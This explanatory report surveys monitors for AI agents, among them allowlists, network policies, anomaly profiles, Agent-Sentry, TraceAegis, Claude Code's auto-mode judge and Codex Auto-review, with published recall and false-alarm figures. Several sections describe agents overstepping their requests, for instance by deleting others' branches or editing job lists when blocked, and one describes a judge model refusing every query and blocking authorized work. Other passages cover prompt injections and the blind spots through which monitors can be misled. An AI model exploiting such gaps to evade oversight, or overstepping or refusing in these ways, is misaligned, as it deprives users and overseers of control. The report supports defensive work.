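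Permitted actions are also easier to list for the benchmarks than for coding. An email tool has a separate field for the recipient, so a rule can check the recipient directly. A shell tool typically takes the entire command as one piece of text, so a rule has to match text and runs into the same difficulties as signatures. A list of benign commands will usually raise a false alarm over a harmless variant.

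### Codex: expected, forbidden and unfamiliar destinations

Network destinations are easier to list than shell commands. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the controls OpenAI puts on its coding agent, Codex. The network policy allows Codex to reach expected domains freely, blocks forbidden ones, and requires approval for any unfamiliar domain.

OpenAI printed a short example of such a configuration. It permits OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, and forbids Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. The agent that wanted to share an error log would therefore be blocked from using Pastebin. If it tried a similar site that the company didn't know about, the request would wait for approval. The list of forbidden sites therefore only has to name those the company never wants approved, whereas under default-allow it would have to name every site the company wants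 to block.

The approver may be the user or, in what OpenAI calls Auto-review mode, a second AI agent. This second agent receives the planned action and its recent context, and can approve low-risk actions and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, so the list of permitted actions can grow as they work.

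The network policy is one of several safeguards. A sandbox limits where Codex can write, and administrators can set requirements that users cannot override. OpenAI records how often the network controls block a request or ask for approval, but it has not published the numbers with this account. The account is evidence that a leading developer considers default-deny practical for network access, but it does not measure how much harm default-deny prevents.

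A list of domains can still be too coarse. An agent may need a code-hosting site to fetch the team's project, but it could also publish a confidential report on the site's public pages. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, allows narrower rules. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?* (2026), NemoClaw blocks every destination that its policy does not list, and each rule can specify the host, the program making the request, the type of request and the path within the site. NemoClaw identifies the program partly by its hash, as application allowlists do. A team could use such a rule to let its version-control program reach only the team's own project on the site.

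### One test command or any Python command

The failing test from earlier shows how much the breadth of a single rule matters. Suppose the project uses Python, and the team wants its agent to run the test without interruption. Suppose also that the monitor is default-deny and has only one rule about commands. A narrow rule permits only `python -m pytest tests/test_invoice.py`. A broad rule permits any command that begins with `python`, and some users write rules this broad.

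| Command | What it does | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python -m pytest tests/test_invoice.py` | Runs the failing test | No flag | No flag |
| `python -m pytest tests/test_invoice.py -v` | Runs it with more detailed output | Flag | No flag |
| `python make_samples.py` | Creates sample invoices for the test | Flag | No flag |
| `python -m pip install` and a package name | Installs the undeclared package | Flag | No flag |
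| `python share_log.py` | Uploads the error log to a public site | Flag | No flag |
| `python tidy.py` | Deletes a branch from the shared server | Flag | No flag |

The narrow rule produces five flags. Two are plainly false alarms, and the agent would trigger both within minutes of starting work. The broad rule is a pure case of the interpreter problem. It produces no flags, so the monitor misses the deleted branch and cannot raise the package or the upload for review, even though it is nominally default-deny.

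A sensible rule lies between the two. The team could permit the test program on any file in the `tests` folder, with a few named output options, which would remove the false alarm about detailed output. The team could then permit `make_samples.py` by name, but the agent edits project files as part of its job, so it could put new instructions in the script and run them under the old permission. Path rules for applications have the same weakness, and the same two remedies work here. The team can keep the script where the agent cannot write, or the monitor can check the script's hash and flag the command if the script has changed.

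Even the narrowest rule does not control the code that the test runs. If the agent has edited that code to upload the error log, no rule about the text of the command can catch the upload, because the text is exactly what the team approved. A network policy can catch it, because the upload has to reach a destination that is not on the permitted list.

This works only if the permitted command stays under the network policy, which is not automatic. In OpenAI's setup, a rule that allows a command lets it run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's published examples are suitably cautious, permitting commands that view proposed code changes or inspect running systems but none that change anything. A rule in the same file that allowed all Python commands would let any script the agent writes run outside the sandbox.

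The network policy would not stop the agent from deleting the branch, however. The agent needs the team's server to fetch and submit code, so the server has to be on the list of permitted destinations. The team could prevent the deletion by giving the agent an account without permission to delete branches.

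## Profiles of normal behavior, from intrusion detection to agent traces

Every entry on a list of permitted actions depends on somebody's judgment about what an agent will need. Software can also infer those needs from records of the agent's past actions, producing a learned profile. A monitor that uses such a profile flags behavior that differs too much from it.

Suppose the team with the failing test saves a month of its agent's runs. It reduces each run to a few features, such as the order of the tool calls, and software records which patterns occur in a profile. The monitor scores each new run by how far it departs from the profile and flags the run if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also raises the false-positive rate.

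The choice of runs and features matters as much as the threshold. If the agent wrongly deleted remote branches twice during that month and nobody noticed, the profile will treat deletion as normal, just as a list made by scanning an infected computer will permit the malware. If the features leave out which servers the agent contacted, no threshold will catch an upload to the wrong one.

### Short sequences of system calls

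A system call is a request that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built profiles from the order in which programs make these calls. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They studied only programs that run with an administrator's powers, because such programs can do the most damage and have a fairly narrow range of behavior.

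Their method slides a window along a record of normal calls and notes which calls come one, two and three places after each call. In their worked example, the normal run has eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The call mmap makes a file's contents available in memory, and getrlimit returns how much of a resource the program may use. This run gives the following profile.

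| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |
| close | | | |

Now suppose a new run is identical except that its fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs in the new run are missing from the profile. The new open comes three places after the first open and two places after read, and it is followed by another open one place later and getrlimit two places later.

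A run of *L* calls, with a window that looks *k* places ahead, contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. With *L* = 8 and *k* = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

The change also puts open directly after the first mmap, a pair the profile accepts because open directly followed the second mmap in the normal run. A profile of this kind therefore accepts some sequences that never occurred as a whole. That reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

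Forrest and colleagues tried the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 test messages that varied in length, destination and other respects, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. The profile needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost all of them appeared within the first 3,000 calls. Ordinary runs of other programs, such as ftp, looked very different from sendmail's profile, with between about 5% and 32% of the pairs mismatched.

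They then tested attacks, failed attacks and one accidental error. These are the mismatch rates for sequences of six calls. The rate for the attack on lpr, a printing program, is based on a separate profile of that program.

| Event | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system log (four runs) | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through sendmail's "decode" address | 0.3% |
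| Attack that makes lpr overwrite a file | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two accounts that forward mail to each other endlessly | 1.8% |

All the attacks departed from the profile to some degree, although the researchers had not included a description of any of them in it. But the forwarding loop, which was not an attack, departed further than the decode attack did, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the loop.

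Forrest and colleagues did not choose a threshold, and they did not measure false alarms on a working mail server. Whenever one of their normal test messages produced a mismatch, they added it to the profile, so the absence of mismatches on those messages is weak evidence of how the profile would perform on real mail. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also collected normal behavior from people's everyday use of the programs.

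A more basic limit of the 1996 method is that it ignores the arguments of each call, so opening and reading a harmless file looks the same as doing so with a file of passwords. The researchers expected the method to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, because the privileged programs would still make their normal calls.

### Why few operators used anomaly detectors

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but people running real networks relied almost entirely on misuse detectors such as Snort. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had worked so much better for product recommendations and spam filtering than for intrusion detection.

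Part of their answer is that learning algorithms are better at recognizing things similar to their training examples than at recognizing new things. A spam filter learns from thousands of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal behavior, and has to assume that anything they leave out is suspicious. This is the closed-world assumption that the title refers to. It works only if the examples cover nearly all normal behavior, which they rarely do.

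Many builders of agent monitors avoid this problem by training on attacked runs as well as benign ones. This makes learning easier, but it brings back some of the weakness of default-allow, because the monitor learns most about attacks that resemble its training examples.

Sommer and Paxson also noted that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion may be very expensive. False alarms are an even bigger problem because attacks are rare, as Axelsson argued.

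They also described a "semantic gap" between detecting that something is unusual and knowing whether it is harmful, which is what the operator needs to know. The forwarding loop shows how much the two can differ. The gap is somewhat narrower for agents, because their actions are easier to read than system calls. Learning that an agent is about to send money to an account number from a stranger's email helps a reviewer judge harm in a way that learning that 1.8% of pairs were mismatches does not. Local policy still matters. For example, a record of past uploads won't show whether a company considers an upload to a public site acceptable.

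Network traffic is also far more varied than the behavior of one mail program. Even without an attack, it can change so much from hour to hour that it is hard to find a stable definition of normal. Sommer and Paxson therefore advised researchers to pick a narrow setting and a specific threat. The agent profiles described below fit this advice because they cover agents with a single job, such as banking or booking travel. A general coding agent's behavior is much closer to the network traffic on which earlier detectors failed.

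Their last complaint was about evaluation. Companies seldom share real traffic, so researchers kept testing on a few public data sets, and the best known were simulations about a decade old. A detector could score well on these for reasons unrelated to attacks.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded agent sessions, some benign and some attacked. The main score was the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. One detector, which was given the names of the tools but none of the text that passed through them, scored 0.898 when sessions from the same task could appear in both training and testing. Its score fell to 0.640 when Zavrak tested it on tasks that were not in the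 training data, because it had mostly learned to recognize tasks.

Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised the score on separate tasks to 0.917, and the best model reached 0.975. Profiles of agents therefore need the arguments, which a profile of sendmail could leave out. Even with the text, one of the detectors caught only 37% of the 57 attacks that changed just the arguments. The higher scores may also be inflated, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the benign sessions came from eight, so a detector could have partly learned that model's writing style.

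### Written specifications as a middle course

In specification-based detection, someone who knows a program well writes down how it should behave, instead of leaving software to infer this from examples. Forrest and colleagues describe 1994 work by Ko, Fink and Levitt, who used a formal language to specify which system calls a privileged program may make and with which arguments. This approach is default-deny, like an application allowlist, but it also covers what a program does after it starts.

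The attack on lpr shows the difference between a learned profile and a specification. Old versions of lpr had only 1,000 names for the files in the print queue and reused them without removing the old files. The attacker got lpr to put a link to the victim's file in the queue, made it cycle through all 1,000 names, and then printed a new file. The new file was given the same name as the link, so lpr wrote it over the victim's file. Against a learned profile, the attack had a mismatch rate of 1.4%, which might or might not exceed the threshold for an alarm. With a specification that lets lpr write only to files in its own queue folder, a monitor would flag the overwrite without any threshold, if it followed the link to the real file.

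A specification can also include legitimate behavior too rare to appear in any recorded run, and it won't include an attack just because one is hidden in the records. But an expert has to understand each program in detail and revise the specification when the program changes. Forrest and colleagues saw it as an advantage of their own approach that they only had to trace normal runs.

Progent's rules about tools and arguments are specifications in this sense, so they suit agents with a few specialized tools better than coding agents.

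### Agent-Sentry: where each value came from

*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a company usually builds an agent for one purpose, so the agent doesn't need every possible combination of its tools. The system learns from recorded runs which combinations are normal and checks new actions against them before the agent executes them. It targets prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The paper doesn't cover general-purpose agents.

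The system lets the agent look things up freely and checks only calls that change something, such as a payment. For each run, it builds a provenance graph, which links each argument of a call to the places its value came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to read `bills.txt` and pay the bill. The agent reads the file and calls its payment tool with an account number and an amount, and the graph links both values to the file. If the user had typed the account number, the graph would link that value to the request instead.

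This is useful because an attacker can change the wording of an injected instruction much more easily than the route by which a value reaches the agent. When Sequeira and colleagues delivered attacks in three wordings, the system blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of them, depending on the wording.

A call then goes through up to three layers.

**A structural classifier** labels each call "allow", "block" or "ambiguous" using only the shape of the graph and where the values came from. In one version, XGBoost, a standard learning method, turns 17 features into a probability that the call is malicious. The classifier allows calls below 0.33, blocks those from 0.66 upward, and passes the rest on as ambiguous. The other version has 11 handwritten detectors. One warns when a sensitive value comes from a tool that never supplied that kind of value in benign runs. Another confirms a call when all its sensitive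 values appear word for word in the user's request. Software then searches the recorded runs for combinations of detectors that fire only on attacks, only on benign calls, or on both, and turns these into rules.

**An allowlist of values** handles the ambiguous tool calls. It holds recipients, account numbers, file references and similar values from past benign runs, each stored with its tool and argument. The layer also checks whether a value came from a trustworthy source. The allowlist leaves out message texts and web addresses, which change too often to list practically.

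**A model judge** decides the cases that are still ambiguous. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the sources of the call's arguments, and short excerpts from any untrusted text those arguments came from. It mainly checks whether a value came from ordinary content, such as the account number printed on a bill, or from a passage that contains instructions for the agent.

The system is only partly default-deny, although its designers describe it as blocking whatever departs from learned behavior. It learns from attacked runs as well as benign ones. In the rule-based version, the first layer allows a call when no rule fires, even though Sequeira and colleagues write that unfamiliar cases go to the judge. Every rule needs at least two detectors to agree, so a call that sets off only one detector passes without reaching the allowlist or the judge.

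### What Agent-Sentry's scores measure

The existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn, contain too few examples of legitimate behavior to train a classifier. Sequeira and colleagues therefore had a language model write 757 more tasks, plus 3,734 paraphrases, for seven agents covering banking, Slack, travel, office work, GitHub, shopping and daily life. The agents' runs on these tasks produced 3,299 benign records and 2,081 successful attacks. A smaller set from the original benchmark tasks has 126 benign records and 544 successful attacks.

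The table gives the share of benign runs the system allowed from start to finish, followed by the share of attacks it blocked in time.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Rule-based version | XGBoost version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | Other generated tasks | 89.3% / 95.3% | 96.4% / 96.8% |
| Original tasks | Held-out runs from the original tasks | 87.1% / 93.2% | 69.1% / 91.2% |
| Generated tasks | Original tasks | 79.1% / 95.0% | 64.4% / 90.9% |
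| Original tasks | The same runs | 95.1% / 94.3% | Not reported |

The last row shows the most prominent result, about 94% of attacks blocked and about 95% of benign runs allowed. (The share of benign runs appears as 95.1% in one place and 95.4% in another, a negligible difference.) Sequeira and colleagues fitted the system to the same runs they tested it on to compare it fairly with Progent, whose policies people write with access to the whole benchmark. The comparison is reasonable, but the result overstates how well the system would handle new runs. The held-out figures of 87.1% and 93.2% are better estimates of that.

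The third row is the closest test of how a profile handles unfamiliar requests. The system blocked about as many attacks as before, but it stopped 21% of benign runs in one version and 36% in the other. Default-deny would fail in the same way, maintaining recall but raising many more false alarms. The original requests often leave the important details to a file, as in the `bills.txt` example, whereas users in the generated tasks usually typed at least one of those details. An account number that comes entirely from a file therefore looks like an attack to a classifier fitted on the generated tasks. Some of the original tasks also required tool sequences that were not in the classifier's training data.

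These rates are somewhat uncertain. The shopping agent had only 11 benign runs on the original tasks, so a single run moves its score by nine percentage points. The tests also replayed recorded runs, so an agent could not recover from a mistaken block by trying something else. All seven agents kept the same tools throughout, even in the third row.

On the generated tasks, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs, partly because a fixed list must permit an email address in every run or in none. In some runs, the user asks the agent to email an office contact called Lily. In others, the user asks it to delete a calendar event, and an attacker's text tells it to email Lily. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the two cases because in the attack, the address comes from text the agent has read and the user never asked for an email.

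This is a good argument against fixed lists, but Sequeira and colleagues gave Progent one fixed policy per agent. In the fuller design that Shi and colleagues tested, a language model writes a policy for each request, so a policy for deleting a calendar event need not permit email. CaMeL, another system in the comparison, plans all its steps from the user's request alone. It blocked 99.3% of attacks on the original tasks but allowed only 31.0% of benign runs.

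It is also unclear how much the learned layers add to accuracy. On the generated tasks, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the whole system. The learned layers do save time. With XGBoost, only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, and the average delay per run falls from 2.4 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. They also limit the damage from a poor judge. With a less carefully written prompt, the same judge blocked only 75.5% of attacks.

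The data has two weaknesses. First, the language model that drives the agent identifies where each value came from, and it may be wrong or under an attacker's influence. Agent-Sentry catches some errors by comparing these attributions with the text the agent read. Second, a run is labeled benign if it contained no planted instructions and the agent completed the user's task. If an overeager agent completed its task but also deleted something it shouldn't have, the system would learn the deletion as normal behavior. The scores therefore provide evidence about hijacked agents, but very little about agents that overstep on their own.

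### TraceAegis: fixed workflows

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to pure default-deny. It learns its profile only from normal runs and flags any path through the tools that it has not seen before.

One of the agents in the TraceAegis paper helps patients at a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks which departments treat the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both orthopedics and psychiatry, and it doesn't matter which the agent contacts first. TraceAegis therefore splits the run into two short paths, one ending at each department, and checks them separately. A new combination of departments raises no alarm as long as each path is familiar.

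A familiar path can still be wrong for the patient, so TraceAegis has a language model write rules from past runs about when each path is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. If the agent sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the calls are in a normal order but the referral breaks the rule, so TraceAegis flags the run.

Liu and colleagues tested this agent and another that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. With the best language model for each agent, TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal runs at the clinic and 93% in purchasing. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 3% of normal runs at the clinic and 6% in purchasing. In purchasing, it caught all 150 runs that took an unfamiliar path, but at most 130 of the 150 that took a familiar path for the wrong reason, for example by sending a request for an auditing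 service to the equipment division.

They also let a technology company's own security testers attack an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such disruptions to the agent's sequence of steps. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the company's ordinary runs it flagged, which is what an operator would most want to know.

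These conditions favor a profile. All three agents follow workflows with a nearly fixed order, much as sendmail did, so a departure from that order is informative. The coding agent with the failing test has no such order. It may read three files or thirty before it edits anything, and it may run the tests before or after. New runs can also add relations between tools to the profile but never remove them. If an attack gets into the training runs unnoticed, the relations it adds will stay in the profile however many benign runs follow.

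Like Agent-Sentry, TraceAegis was tested only on agents whose tools it had already profiled, so neither set of tests shows what happens when an agent is given a new tool.

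## Model judges that ask whether the user authorized the action

A monitor can also recognize benign behavior by comparing each action with what the user asked for. This suits coding agents, whose benign behavior changes with every task, because a model judge reads each task's request. The same command can therefore get different verdicts in different sessions. In the failing-test example, the user asked only for a working test, so deleting the `old-invoices` branch from the server goes beyond the request. The deletion would be part of the job if the user had asked for it once the test passed.

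### The default inside a model judge

Users' requests often leave unclear which actions they authorize. "Fix the failing test" covers editing the function, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may upload the error log to a public site. The judge still has to give a verdict, so its instructions need a default for cases where it can't tell whether the user agreed. A default-deny judge is told to flag any action the user hasn't authorized, so it flags the upload. A default-allow judge is told to flag only what the user would clearly object to, so it may let the upload through.

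An agent would be nearly useless if the strict instruction applied to everything it did, because it makes dozens of small choices in a session that the user didn't ask for, such as adding the sample invoices. Designers therefore require clear permission only for actions that could do real damage. This means they have to describe harmful actions even for a monitor that is supposed to recognize benign ones.

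### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Most actions in auto mode never reach the judge, because the software first applies the user's rules and allows reads and edits inside the project. According to Anthropic, the software suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, while auto mode is on. A narrow rule that permits one test command still applies.

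The edits pass without review because agents make them constantly and the team can inspect them afterward through version control. Anthropic has since made an exception for certain protected files.

Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. As of November 2026, the judge is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic doesn't want the agent to persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't see the results of tool calls either, so instructions that an attacker planted in a web page can't reach it directly. Anthropic accepts that this leaves the judge unable to check some details. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the judge can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up.

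Anthropic also tested the judge with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when its input included the agent's explanations and the tool results. With only the tool calls as input, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The judge's instructions require it to assess what an action would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to consider the script's contents. It then makes three checks.

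1. **Block rules.** At launch there were more than twenty. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without a reason, and skipping review or disturbing other people's work.
2. **Exceptions.** These let through actions such as installing a declared package.
3. **The user's intent.** Here the instructions are strict: "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized" until the user says otherwise. For example, a user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Anthropic wants the judge to block that, because the user never named the job and it might belong to someone else. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix anything.

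The strict rule on intent's place in the sequence seems to limit it, because Anthropic describes the user's words mainly as a way to lift or add a block. The rule would stop nearly all work if taken literally. By default, auto mode allows a command that no block rule covers, so the agent can create its sample invoices. A command that a block rule does cover needs the user's clear permission, so the judge should stop the undeclared package, the upload and the branch deletion.

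Some block rules are themselves partly default-deny. For example, if the agent tries to delete a whole folder but gives its location only as a variable, the judge may be unable to determine what would be deleted. In that case, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path.

Permission must be specific. A user who writes "you can force-push" hasn't authorized anything, because the message doesn't name the branch whose history the push would overwrite on the server. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also add restrictions, and after a message such as "don't push", the judge blocks pushes it would normally allow. The judge finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation, so a restriction is lost if the software shortens a long session and drops the message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule instead.

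By August 2026, Anthropic had also added "hard denies", which block certain actions in auto mode even if the user authorizes them. One such action is sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to switch modes or run the command themselves.

### Why the second stage misses more

The judge's first pass is quick, leans toward blocking, and outputs only yes or no. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the quick pass alone and then the two together.

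| | Benign actions flagged (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning pass reviews only the actions that the quick pass has flagged, so it can remove flags but not add any. Removing a flag eliminates a false alarm if the flag was mistaken and adds a miss if it was correct. The reasoning pass removed about 95% of the mistaken flags and about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if overeager actions are as rare as they seem to be.

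The 17% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 52 cases, of which the judge missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. A judge may well miss those more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but treated something the user had said as permission for it. For example, one user wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the judge accepted this as consent to a force push, which the message didn't mention. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. This may be why the second stage lowers recall, since a judge with time to reason has more opportunity to find a remark that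 resembles consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic had more success with attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some of those the judge missed. Anthropic then gave the judge more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The judge's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement is weak evidence that the judge would misread consent less often in ordinary sessions.

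### Auto-review and the sandbox boundary

In its standard configuration, OpenAI's Codex needs approval only for actions outside its sandbox, which lets it read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands without network access. Since April 2026, users have been able to leave that approval to a second agent by using Auto-review mode.

Only actions that the sandbox doesn't permit are reviewed, and the second agent decides which of those pass. This arrangement is therefore default-allow inside the sandbox and default-deny at its edge.

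According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing agent receives the user's messages, the visible remarks of the agent under review, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It doesn't receive that agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks for missing facts but rarely does. Because it can read tool results, it has more information than Anthropic's judge about what a command would affect, but it can also be exposed to text that an attacker planted in those results.

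OpenAI designed the reviewer to block serious or irreversible harm, such as sending secrets to an untrusted site, hunting for credentials or weakening security broadly.

When the reviewer denies an action, the software gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to seek the same result another way. The agent has to find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one more attempt at a denied action, but the reviewer checks that attempt too and can deny it again.

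*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that inside OpenAI, the agent found another acceptable way to proceed after more than half of denials. The paper also tests recall on three collections of harmful actions.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
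| Synthetic prompt injections that aim to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent runs | 96.1% |

The two highest figures came from favorable conditions. On MonitoringBench, the reviewer got credit for a run if it would have rejected at least one action in it. Recall on prompt injections drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers judged most of the additional misses too minor to block. In a sample of requests from OpenAI's own staff, the reviewer approved 99.1% of those that users had approved, so its false-positive rate on requests was probably about 1%.

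These figures cover only requests that reach the reviewer. An agent that deletes the wrong file inside its own folder never makes a request, so the 90.3% doesn't reflect that harm. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could stay inside the sandbox or make requests that look harmless. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

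An outside test suggests that Auto-review stops many prompt injections. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI soon released a new version of Auto-review, which could score differently.

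None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that auto mode's judge works, because on average just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with no permission checks, so the judge had very little left to catch.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

A judge's hardest cases may be ordinary requests that leave the target unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running in auto mode, 128 ordinary requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named the exact target. Others referred to "my stale job for ticket 4812" or to a whole range of tickets, and some dropped the word "my". The permitted items sat next to others with very similar names that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

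For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to affect, and they counted an action that affected any other item as unauthorized. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorized ones.

| Actions | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
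| The 160 that the judge examined | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| The 93 file edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits got through because auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project. In the simulated environment, the lists of jobs and stored files were themselves files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it edited the list. On a real cluster, editing a local file wouldn't stop a job, so this part of the result is partly an artifact of the simulation. But some teams control their servers through configuration files kept with their code, and an unreviewed edit to one of those files could take down a service.

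The judge's results on the actions it did examine are a bigger problem for checking authorization. It blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions and 32% of the authorized ones, so a block did not indicate whether the user had given permission. Ji and colleagues suspect that the judge reacted to how an action looked. It was more likely to block commands that deleted many things at once than a precise command that deleted a colleague's branch. It was also stricter when the target was a production system, which reduced misses from 88% to 75% but raised false alarms from 9% to 35%.

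Auto mode made little difference to the outcome of whole tasks. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of them safely, compared with 29.7% when the same model ran with no permission checks.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from different kinds of cases, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from real sessions in which somebody had recognized the action as wrong, so the actions were recognizable. Ji and colleagues built tasks in which the agent and the judge both had to guess where the user's permission ended, and they say the two rates aren't comparable. Neither collection is a random sample of the harm agents do, so the miss rate in everyday use could differ from both.

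### When nobody has stated the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of such misses. In November 2026, the researchers ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judges in these products approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. As in the earlier test, the rates at which each judge blocked authorized and unauthorized actions did not differ significantly.

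They then checked what information the judge would have needed to reach each verdict. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but that rule was not in the request or anything else the judge was given.

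A stricter default wouldn't have solved this. If the judge can't distinguish the user's files from a colleague's, or doesn't treat the difference as relevant, it will treat both deletions alike. Default-deny would block both, wrongly stopping the deletion of the user's files, and default-allow would let both through, wrongly permitting the deletion of the colleague's.

Yang and colleagues therefore added to each request one sentence stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to the "auth" project. They had each product judge the same recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

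| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which no change of default or threshold could achieve.

Stronger models didn't have this effect. With a more capable judge, Codex missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77. When Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge, the model refused to answer any of the 197 questions it received in the reasoning pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code therefore missed only one of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of ten, but its false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

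Information about an action's targets helped the judges only when the user's limits were stated. Yang and colleagues tested this with nine models under the same procedure. With the original requests, the judges missed 58% of violations on average, and 62% when they could also read the results of earlier tool calls. With the limits stated, seeing those results reduced misses from 9% to 2%. The results can matter because a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the job's owner appears only in the result of an earlier query. The judges in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't see such results. Leaving them out protects Anthropic's judge from planted instructions, but it also removes information that would help when the user has carefully specified whose jobs the agent may cancel.

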